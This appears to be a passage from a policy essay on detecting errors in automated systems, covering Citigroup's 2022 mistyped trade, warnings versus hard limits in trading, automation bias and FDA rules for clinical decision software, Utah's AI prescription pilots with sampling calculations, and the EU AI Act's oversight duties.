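The certificate that the chief executive signed in March 2012 had not helped. By mistake, it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply, though he and eight senior employees who signed supporting statements believed that the firm did comply. In its reviews, Knight had largely listed its existing controls and checked that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise. It fixed that problem but didn't look more broadly at whether it could stop erroneous orders.

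### Citigroup, 2022

On 2 May 2022, a British bank holiday, a trader at Citigroup Global Markets Limited wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk of a client's trade. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the bank's two British regulators, describe what went wrong. The PRA, or Prudential Regulation Authority, is the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms.

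The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index instead of the box for the dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the program created a basket of orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 stocks.

The trader then checked a single field that normally showed the basket's value. The data feed behind it was down, and the program had substituted a price of minus one. The field therefore read minus 58 million, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the true value.

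Next, a window opened with 711 warnings, of which the trader could see 18 without scrolling. The trader could either cancel the whole basket or override all the warnings that could be overridden, and overrode them without reading the full list. The most important warning, at the bottom, was that the program could not calculate the basket's total value because market data was missing. The missing data had therefore weakened both the trader's own check and the warning that should have caught a failed check. A final window did show a total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

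| Stage | Result | Value stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits on individual orders | Blocked 58 orders | $248 billion |
| List of warnings and final confirmation | Trader dismissed both | None |
| Entry to the execution system | Seven orders failed because of missing data and closed markets | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls during trading | Suspended 242 orders | $163 billion |
| Trader's cancellation after about 14 minutes | Cancelled the remaining orders | Almost $25 billion |
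| Sold | Shares traded on exchanges in 13 countries | $1.4 billion was not stopped |

The hard limits applied to each stock separately and were very high. The value limit was $2 billion per order, while the average order in the mistaken basket was about $1.3 billion. The limit was roughly 12,000 times the average order in the basket the trader intended, which was about $166,000, so it was far too high to catch an ordinary mistake. A limit on the basket's total value would have cancelled every order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the accident, but the London desk had none.

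Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5 to 15 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and had not reviewed it since. The control suspended only eight orders. A lucky choice of execution method did more to limit the sales. The trader had chosen an algorithm that spread them over the rest of the day, so only a small part of the basket reached the market before the trader cancelled it.

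Two teams were supposed to notice the problem. The desk that normally monitored the bank's own orders was on leave, and a desk that usually looked after clients was covering for it. Within six seconds, 284 alerts about unusually large orders appeared on the covering desk's screen. The desk didn't escalate them. While European share prices fell, it called other trading desks and searched the news to find out why. The second team's system had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket, then followed up four hours later when nobody replied.

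The trader found the mistake at 9:07, while checking the desk's overall exposure to confirm that a colleague had recorded the client's trade. Cancelling took several attempts and another three minutes. A broad index of European shares outside the UK had fallen by just over 4 per cent within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

The FCA fined the company £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, each after a 30 per cent discount for settling. Blaming the company more than the trader makes sense here, because the PRA expects firms' systems to block mistyped orders and so must assume that traders will sometimes enter them. The normal monitoring desk was also short-staffed, with a post vacant for a year.

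### Warnings and limits

A warning, or soft block, leaves the decision with the person who may have made the mistake. A limit, or hard block, stops the order whatever that person thinks. In the Citigroup case, automatic controls stopped about 94 per cent of the basket by value and warnings to the trader stopped none of it. (The monitoring desk could have released the suspended orders, but the trader would have needed its help.)

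Both controls compare an order with a threshold, so both miss some errors and raise some false alarms. A trader can dismiss a false warning with a click, which encourages firms to issue warnings freely. As the share of warnings that are correct falls, traders learn to dismiss them, as doctors are tempted to do with alerts from hospital software. Wrongly blocking an order can make the firm miss a trade, so firms tend to set hard limits high and let smaller errors through. New York's $4 billion limit would still have allowed a basket nearly 70 times larger than the trader intended. Firms therefore need warnings for errors too small to trigger a hard limit, but they should assume that traders will ignore some of those warnings.

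Citigroup had evidence that its traders were used to the warnings. After an earlier mistake in November 2020, a trader explained that the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. A few months earlier, according to the PRA, internal auditors had found that nobody was monitoring whether overrides were appropriate. A firm can record overrides cheaply. If traders dismiss a particular warning 99 times in 100 and are nearly always right, the firm should change the warning's threshold or remove the warning.

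ESMA recommends that overriding a warning should take some effort, such as entering the details of the order again. This resembles the cognitive forcing functions that make people commit to a judgement first. How well it works depends on what the trader has to enter. The Citigroup trader might have typed 58 million into the wrong box twice. Asking for the intended value in dollars and comparing it with the basket's value would have exposed the error, provided the program had the prices to value the basket.

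A limit can end up serving only as a warning if traders can change it. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders in another part of Citigroup's London business made about 985 changes to a limit on the value of their automated price quotes without the approval that the firm's policy required, which they didn't know they needed. Thirty-one of the changes raised the limit.

Limits can also fail silently. Before the May 2021 incident, Citigroup had asked its engineers to switch off a check that duplicated another one. Because of a bug, this also switched off the control against duplicate orders, so the system did not raise the alert it should have. The exchange noticed the abnormal orders at 2:27 p.m., and Citigroup stopped them by 2:45 p.m., after sending more than a million. At 600 a second, it sent about 650,000 of them after the exchange had noticed. Bainbridge asked who notices when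 the alarm fails. In algorithmic trading, a firm can find out whether its controls work by regularly sending deliberately bad orders through a copy of its whole system and confirming that it blocks them. The PRA criticised Citigroup for testing its systems only one at a time.

### The 2025 review and later changes

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) examined ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. All ten had adequate limits on orders before they reached the market, and the FCA thought yearly self-assessments had improved since its previous review in 2018.

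It found more weaknesses in what people did. Some firms had not clearly decided who was responsible for their controls. At some firms, compliance staff did not understand the algorithms well enough to challenge the traders, and some self-assessments left out parts of RTS 6.

The FCA also found that a few people at some firms had to investigate a large volume of alerts, and that alerts often took longer to close where there was no formal procedure. These alerts were about possible market manipulation, and RTS 6 allows a firm's system to produce them on the following trading day. The five-second alerts about malfunctioning algorithms are separate, so the finding is not evidence that firms were slow to stop those algorithms. But a firm can meet a deadline for generating alerts and still have too few people to read them. RTS 6 requires staff to respond "in a timely manner" without setting a limit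 in seconds.

The review gives only limited reassurance about the most important kind of control. It covered ten firms, none of them large banks like Citigroup, and relied heavily on the firms' own assessments and supporting documents. Knight had also assessed its own controls and concluded that they complied. The FCA asked two of the ten firms to formally attest that they would make progress, and had sent no further data requests by September 2025, according to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

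The rules have changed little since. In October 2025 the FCA reworded the article on self-assessment but kept the yearly review. In 2026 it proposed moving the standard for trading venues (RTS 7) into its handbook and revoking RTS 8, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments*. Neither proposal concerns RTS 6.

In the EU, ESMA (2026) issued its briefing in February to make national regulators more consistent. The briefing isn't binding, but ESMA uses it to close an important loophole: a block doesn't count as a hard block if a trader or trading desk can override it. Under the briefing, traders also shouldn't split a blocked order into smaller ones to get round a limit.

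The briefing warns that an AI trading model can change a little each time a firm recalibrates it, until it behaves quite differently from the version the firm tested. It suggests that firms consider retesting models after retraining them. Trading algorithms that use AI are not currently on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk systems, so RTS 6 remains the main source of detection duties for them. The limits it requires work even when no one understands why the model sent an order.

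### The cost of stopping

Hard limits sometimes block legitimate orders. In May 2018 a client asked Citigroup to transfer a large holding by buying and selling 3.5 million shares of the same stock at the closing price. The two orders should have cancelled each other out, but each exceeded the exchange's €20 million limit for a single order, so the exchange rejected both.

Citigroup's staff saw the rejected purchase first and split it in two. They sent an order to buy 2 million shares before the closing auction ended, but noticed the rejected sale only afterwards. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and the firm lost $2.7 million. The exchange's limit worked as intended. The loss came from Citigroup's software, which didn't check orders against that limit in advance, and from a monitoring screen that didn't show the two orders were linked. Citigroup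 later made its software check the exchange's limits. A firm that uses hard limits also needs a quick, safe way to handle the good orders they block.

Using a kill function can leave a firm with unwanted positions, because it cancels waiting orders but doesn't reverse completed trades. Disconnecting Knight's router would have left the firm with the positions it had already built up. A kill function can also interrupt a legitimate pair of trades. If a firm has sold shares to a client and is still buying them in the market, cancelling the purchases exposes it to a rise in the price.

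Stopping can also harm other people, especially when prices are falling. The FCA describes algorithmic trading firms as a major source of liquidity, meaning other investors rely on them to be ready to buy and sell. Suppose five such firms each offer to buy 2,000 shares at £10.00 and another 2,000 at every penny below that. An investor who sells 20,000 shares pushes the price down only to £9.99. If four of the firms stop, the same sale pushes it to £9.91. The lower price may then trigger other firms' limits and stop them too.

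RTS 6 provides for this by requiring a policy on when to use the kill function, arrangements for managing the remaining orders and positions, and a way to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading. It is hard to judge from enforcement cases how well these plans work in a real crash, because most cases concern firms that stopped too late or had too few controls. Regulators are less likely to investigate a firm that stopped unnecessarily.

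A firm can compare the two risks roughly. If *p* is the chance that the system is faulty, *L* the loss from letting it run while staff investigate, and *C* the cost of stopping it, the firm should stop when

*p* × *L* > *C*.

Knight lost about $10 million for each minute of the fault. At that rate, leaving a faulty router running during a ten-minute investigation would cost $100 million. If switching it off for those ten minutes would cost $2 million, stopping is worthwhile once the chance of a fault exceeds 2 per cent. Senior staff saw an account go far past its limit, which indicated a much higher chance than that.

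The calculation is less reliable in a crash, because other investors bear some of the costs whether the firm stops supplying liquidity or keeps sending bad orders. During its fault, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading in 37 stocks whose prices each moved by more than 10 per cent. A firm that can identify the faulty program can reduce both risks by cancelling only that program's orders. For cases where it can't, it should decide in advance how large an unexplained position justifies stopping all its trading, and authorise the staff on duty to do so without waiting for a diagnosis.

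## The duty to review each recommendation: clinical decision support

Clinical decision support software ranges from pop-up warnings about drug interactions to language models that suggest a diagnosis. A doctor using it usually has more time than a trader facing a faulty router. The advice concerns one patient, and the doctor can look at the patient, the notes or the scan before accepting it. The doctor can check each output when it appears, and doesn't have to keep watching for something that may never happen. But a doctor may see dozens of outputs a day and has to pick out the few that are wrong.

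### The FDA's independent-review criterion

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much of the software that helps doctors diagnose and treat disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision support from the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets the exemption. Software escapes regulation as a device only if it meets all four of these criteria:

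1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it when deciding about an individual patient.

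The fourth criterion creates a detection duty indirectly. It lets a company sell software without FDA review on the assumption that a doctor will catch bad advice, but it doesn't require doctors to do anything. If doctors can't catch it, the exemption removes FDA review without replacing it with an effective check.

To meet the criterion, the FDA recommends that the maker state the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the information it needs. The maker should also explain in plain language how it developed and tested the algorithm. Each recommendation should come with the relevant facts about the patient, including any data that is missing or looks wrong. (Missing data defeated the Citigroup trader's main check.)

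One of the FDA's examples is a program that lists treatments for kidney failure. It can qualify if it identifies the guidelines it follows and shows how the patient fits them. Another program, which suggests follow-up after a mammogram, does not qualify, even though its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The doctor can't see which facts led to the recommendation and doesn't know enough about the training data to judge whether the results apply to their own patients.

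A doctor can check a guideline in a minute or two, but a statistical model is much harder to check, even if the maker discloses everything the FDA recommends. This is because validation results show how often the software is wrong, but a doctor can't tell from them whether it is wrong about a particular patient. The criterion also depends on what the maker intends the software to let doctors do. The FDA says some developers may need to test usability, but it doesn't require them to measure how many wrong recommendations doctors catch.

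The guidance is not binding. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the FDA issued it on 6 January 2026 to replace a 2022 version and made a minor correction later that month. The FDA still considers software to fail the third criterion if it gives one specific answer instead of options. But it no longer intends to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This change makes independent review more important, because a doctor can simply accept a single answer but has to choose from a list.

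### Time-critical decisions

Software for urgent decisions generally fails the fourth criterion, because the FDA thinks a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. It also says that automation bias increases when people must act quickly. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA moved this limit from the third criterion to the fourth without changing its overall approach, and still has not defined "time critical". The FDA's examples give some idea of what it considers time critical.

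| FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules | FDA regulates the software as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicts the risk of one in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and a year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery from near real-time measurements |

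The FDA also regulates software that raises an alarm for a stroke or for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used sepsis alarm in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. The alarm raised alerts in 18 per cent of hospital stays, yet missed 67 per cent of the patients who had sepsis, and only 12 per cent of its alerts were correct. A doctor reviewing alerts one at a time could not have discovered these rates, which the researchers calculated from the records of more than 38,000 hospital stays.

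The FDA is right that people can't review advice they have no time to read, but its categories only roughly match the time doctors have. A hospital doctor who learns that a patient may have a heart attack within 24 hours can often spend ten minutes on the notes. A family doctor with a full waiting room may have 30 seconds for a recommendation about back pain. The FDA expects the intended user to have "sufficient time and training", but the doctor's employer sets the length of appointments.

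### Malpractice and AI advice

If a patient is harmed, the law of malpractice, or professional negligence, determines whether the doctor must pay. Doctors must use the skill and care of a competent doctor in the same field, and the patient must prove that a lapse caused the injury. American courts have traditionally judged competence largely by customary practice. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence judges, approved a summary that gives more weight to what is reasonable.

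*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) applies the traditional standard to treatment advice. The table lists the four combinations that end in harm.

| What the AI recommended | What the doctor did | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care, wrongly | Followed it | Not liable |
| Unusual care, wrongly | Followed it | Liable |
| Standard care, rightly | Overrode it | Liable |
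| Unusual care, rightly | Overrode it | Not liable |

The result depends on whether the patient received standard care, regardless of whether the AI was right. The safest course for a doctor is therefore to follow AI only when it recommends what most doctors would do anyway. That protects patients from strange mistakes but wastes good advice that is unusual. The table is less helpful for diagnosis, where the court must decide whether a competent doctor would have recognised the disease from the evidence available. The standard can also change. Once most radiologists use AI to look for bleeding in the brain, a radiologist who doesn't may fall short of it.

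Jurors may not see it the same way. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, participants judged the doctor more favourably for following the advice than for rejecting it. When the AI had recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice gave the doctor no similar advantage, even though the patient then received standard care.

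Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) studied missed diagnoses in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. In one case, a radiologist failed to spot a brain bleed. About 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient when nobody had used AI, 50 per cent when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 73 per cent when the AI had found it but the radiologist had disagreed. Participants were more lenient if they learned how often the AI was wrong. In a later experiment by the same group, about three-quarters sided against a radiologist who had read the scan only once, with the AI's result already on screen, compared with about half when the radiologist had also read it before seeing that result.

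These participants read short summaries, heard no expert witnesses and didn't deliberate, so real juries could differ. But the results suggest that disagreeing with an AI is legally riskier than agreeing with it. A radiologist who believes this has a reason to accept doubtful flags and send more healthy patients for tests. The FDA's criterion assumes that doctors will use their own judgement, but juries may find them liable for doing so. Courts could reduce this conflict by always admitting evidence of how many false flags the AI raises.

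### Overridden alerts and alert fatigue

Medication alerts provide the longest record of how doctors review advice from software. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the program warns of problems such as the patient's allergy to it. The FDA lists warnings about allergies and drug interactions among the functions that can fall outside its regulation of medical devices.

Doctors override most of these alerts. In a 2006 review, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues found override rates from 49 to 96 per cent. A high rate can mean that doctors are careless or that the alerts are poor. To find out which, Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) examined 157,483 alerts from outpatient care in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*. Doctors overrode 53 per cent of them. Reviewers checked a sample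 of patients' records and judged 53 per cent of the overrides in it appropriate. If the sample was representative, doctors wrongly dismissed about a quarter of all alerts.

The averages hide a large difference between types of alert.

| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides that were appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Drug or dose unsuitable for the patient's kidney function | 78% | 12% |

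Doctors dismissed allergy and kidney alerts equally often, but they were nearly always right to dismiss the allergy alerts and nearly always wrong to dismiss the kidney ones. A hospital that looked only at override rates would have missed this difference. Many of the allergy alerts could have been removed safely, which might have helped doctors notice the kidney alerts.

*Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit* (Wong, Amato and colleagues, 2018) found that about 82 per cent of overrides were appropriate. The inappropriate ones were six times as likely as the appropriate ones to be associated with actual or potential harm from the drug.

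Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to alerts as their number grows. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) found that clinicians became 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder they received in the same visit. Repeated reminders about the same patient also reduced acceptance. A software company that adds an alert to protect itself from lawsuits therefore makes its other alerts less effective. It is unrealistic to require doctors to consider every alert carefully, but a hospital can realistically count its alerts, check a sample of overrides and switch off useless alerts.

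### When the advice is wrong

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether radiologists notice wrong advice when they can see all the evidence themselves. As the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a score on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested score. The radiologists believed these suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

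| Radiologists' experience | Correct scores when the suggestion was right | Correct scores when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong score more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The study compared these results with those for correct suggestions, which presumably helped, so the difference overstates the harm of wrong advice relative to no advice. Nobody's health was at stake, and 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong, a much higher error rate than a hospital would accept from a real product. But a lower error rate would probably give radiologists more reason to trust the suggestions, so it might not make them any better at catching mistakes.

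FDA-style independent review was fully possible here, because each suggestion was based on an image on the screen. (Software that analyses mammograms is still a device under the first criterion.) Evidently, people who can check the evidence don't always form their own view of it.

Language models produce the same effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan could consult a model's advice on six written cases. One group received only correct advice, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 84.9 per cent and the second 73.3 per cent. The effect appeared even though all the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

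Other studies found effects in the same direction. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy below what people achieved with no AI. It also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees are more likely to agree with wrong outputs, and that explanations don't consistently help and sometimes increase trust in those outputs. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and biased suggestions greatly reduced the gain. Less experienced doctors thus seem to benefit most from the advice and to be least able to tell when it is wrong.

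Doctors also ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomised trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model scored a median of 76 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Some doctors may have asked it poor questions, but others presumably saw the right answer and didn't use it.

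Later trials are more encouraging. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025) notes that a model improved doctors' decisions about managing patients, although doctors with the model did no better than the model alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) tested a tool that made suggestions during spoken consultations, while the doctor was still questioning the patient. It found signs of over-reliance, and its discussion suggests that the value of such tools depends partly on how they fit into a doctor's reasoning.

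As software improves, reviewing its advice can do more harm than good. Suppose it is wrong about 20 patients in 1,000. A doctor who catches half of those errors saves ten patients from a wrong decision. But if the same doctor also overrides 3 per cent of the 980 correct recommendations, about 29 patients get a wrong decision who would otherwise have had a right one. If all errors are equally serious, review helps only when

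*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *F*,

where *p* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *H* the share of those that the doctor corrects, and *F* the share of right recommendations that the doctor wrongly overrides. In this example *F* must stay below about 1 per cent. Errors are seldom equally serious, and a doctor who catches only the most dangerous ones may still be worth having. But a law that requires review of every recommendation should not assume that the review makes patients safer.

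### Better detection and lost skill

AI can improve detection overall even if it sometimes misleads people. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), AI sorted one group's mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of these mammograms, and two read those with the highest risk. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it, and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent. Recalls for further tests did not increase significantly.

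The order in which the radiologist and the software assess a mammogram may matter. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered more than 460,000 women in Germany's screening programme. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the AI found it highly suspicious, the software asked the radiologist to look again. These second looks led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the study is weaker evidence than the Swedish trial. But the design gives the radiologist and the software the tasks that are easier for them, because the radiologist commits to a judgement first and the software, which doesn't get tired, checks every case.

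Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) tested a similar arrangement in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, which covers 39,849 visits to clinics in Nairobi. A language model checked clinicians' work in the background and interrupted them mainly when it found a possible mistake. Clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it.

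Over time, though, relying on AI may weaken the skill that doctors need to check it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it to help find growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after.

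This is what one would expect from Bainbridge's argument about unpractised skills, but the study was observational. The centres were also busier in the later period, and tired or hurried doctors would find fewer growths even if their skills had not declined. If the effect is real, a standard that requires doctors to catch AI's errors becomes less realistic the longer they use AI, unless hospitals have them do some work unaided.

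### Hospitals and the anti-discrimination rule

Bias against a group of patients rarely shows in a single recommendation, so a US rule, 45 CFR 92.210, places a duty on organisations. According to Crowell's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, the rule covers hospitals, other healthcare providers and health insurers.

The rule forbids them to discriminate through their use of "patient care decision support tools", a term that includes paper charts as well as AI. They also have an "ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts" to identify tools that use variables measuring race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability (wording from CustomsMobile's reproduction, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*). They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify. The last two duties have applied since May 2025.

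This is fairly realistic, because a hospital can list its tools and ask suppliers what data they use. But the duty to identify covers only tools that measure one of those characteristics. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a widely used program that did not use race. It predicted the cost of patients' care and used that as a measure of how ill they were. Hospitals spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses, so the program ranked Black patients as healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised their share of those who qualified for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. A hospital could meet the duty to identify tools that measure race without ever examining this one, although the general ban on discrimination would still apply.

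The rule's practical force is now uncertain. In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced that a court had struck down the gender-identity provisions of the wider 2024 regulation, and said it would continue to enforce the rest. In July, HHS ended liability for unintended discriminatory effects under Title VI, the main civil rights law on race in federally funded programmes. The July announcement does not list section 92.210 among its changes, but few hospitals choose software in order to discriminate, and a department that focuses on intent has less reason to pursue a hospital that overlooked a biased tool.

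### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot that gradually removes the review of each recommendation. The pilot uses an app from Nolla Health that prescribes creams and other topical treatments for acne. Patients answer a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the app accepts only mild to moderate cases and refers severe or complex ones to a doctor. *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (ABC News, 2026) describes the pilot's three stages.

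| Stage | Patients | Review by doctors | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two doctors approve every prescription before the patient receives it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | After that | One doctor reviews a 10 per cent sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a doctor | None stated |

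To move to the next stage, the company needs the state's written approval, at least 95 per cent agreement between the AI and the doctors, and no serious adverse events.

Utah has put the duty of detection on the company, Nolla. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla is "fully responsible" for monitoring, and its terms of service can't exclude liability for harm from the AI's outputs. The agreement lasts 12 months and leaves federal law in force. Under the FDA's interpretation, an app that analyses images of skin and advises patients directly would seem to be a medical device, regardless of what Utah permits.

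Utah had already tried staged review with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions. The pilot covers 192 drugs, with doctors reviewing the first 250 patients' cases in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that the state refused because a doctor was still approving every renewal. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious incidents, and the company had rated its AI's disagreements with doctors as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst, according to the department's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

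The campaign group Public Citizen objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that such designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous". That is true, and patients outside the sample don't get a doctor's check. But the value of continuous review depends on how many errors doctors catch, and the trials above suggest that they miss many. A doctor who examines 100 cases carefully may learn more about the software than one who rushes through 1,000.

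### What a sample can reveal

The early stages provide less evidence than they may seem to. If doctors agree with the AI in 95 of the first 100 cases, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 89 to 98 per cent. If none of the 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate of such events could still be as high as 3 per cent. After 500 patients with none, it could be as high as 0.6 per cent.

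Doctors who defer to the AI also raise the agreement rate. Suppose 10 per cent of the AI's prescriptions are wrong, and the doctors reject half of those and approve the rest. They then disagree with only 5 per cent of all prescriptions, and the company meets its target. The company would learn more if the doctors wrote down their own prescription before they saw the AI's.

In the third stage, the number of cases in the sample matters more than the percentage. If a share *p* of prescriptions is faulty, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains at least one faulty prescription is

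1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Share of prescriptions that are faulty | Sample of 10 | Sample of 100 | Sample of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |

If the app issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, the doctor reviews 100. That would almost certainly expose a fault that affects one patient in 20, but exposing one that affects one in 1,000 would probably take several months. The doctor would have to review 2,995 prescriptions to have a 95 per cent chance of reading at least one such case, and about twice as many to have the same chance of recognising one if they miss half of the faulty prescriptions they read.

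Sampling therefore detects common faults well, such as an update that suddenly makes many prescriptions wrong, but rare ones poorly. It also comes too late for most of the patients affected. These weaknesses are acceptable for acne creams, where a mistake usually means irritated skin or a few wasted weeks, but not for a drug that occasionally kills, unless automatic limits block the dangerous prescriptions first. Reviewing every side effect helps with rare faults, but only if patients report the effects and somebody connects them with the drug. The company should return to full review after any major update, since earlier samples came from different software.

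Planting known errors in the sample would show what share of errors the reviewers miss. If they catch 30 of 50 planted errors and find three real faults among 300 prescriptions, the best estimate of the true fault rate is about 1.7 per cent rather than 1 per cent, provided the real faults are about as hard to spot as the planted ones.

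## What AI oversight rules require deployers to detect

The EU AI Act imposes the same oversight duties on uses of AI as different as marking exams and assessing asylum claims, whereas legislators and regulators wrote the duties of drivers, armed forces and trading firms separately. Article 14 sets out what the provider must do so that people can oversee a system. The provider is the body that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. Article 26 sets out what the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must do. Neither article applies until December 2027, when the first systems come under them.

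Both articles cover only high-risk systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's text of the amended Act, shows that few of the machines discussed so far qualify. Medical devices are the main exception. The Act excludes AI that serves only military purposes and leaves cars largely to vehicle safety law. Trading algorithms are not on its list of high-risk uses, which consists mostly of decisions about people, such as who gets a job interview, a loan, a welfare payment or a visa.

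### Whom the verbs bind

| Clause | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use |
| 14(3) | Provider | Build in oversight measures, or specify measures for the deployer to carry out |
| 14(4) | Provider | Enable overseers to understand, monitor, interpret, override and stop the system, and to stay aware of automation bias |
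| 14(5) | Provider, through measures that restrict the deployer | Ensure that two people confirm certain biometric matches before anyone acts on them |
| 26(1) | Deployer | Take measures to ensure that it uses the system according to the instructions |
| 26(2) | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| 26(5) | Deployer | Monitor the system, report risks and serious incidents, and suspend use if there is a risk |
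| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control, normally for at least six months |

These clauses do not bind the person overseeing the system unless that person is also the deployer, as a self-employed recruiter would be. Article 14 describes what overseers must be able to do, and Article 26 requires their employer to choose and support them. An employee who misses a faulty output breaches neither article, although the employer may discipline them and negligence law still applies. A large company that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

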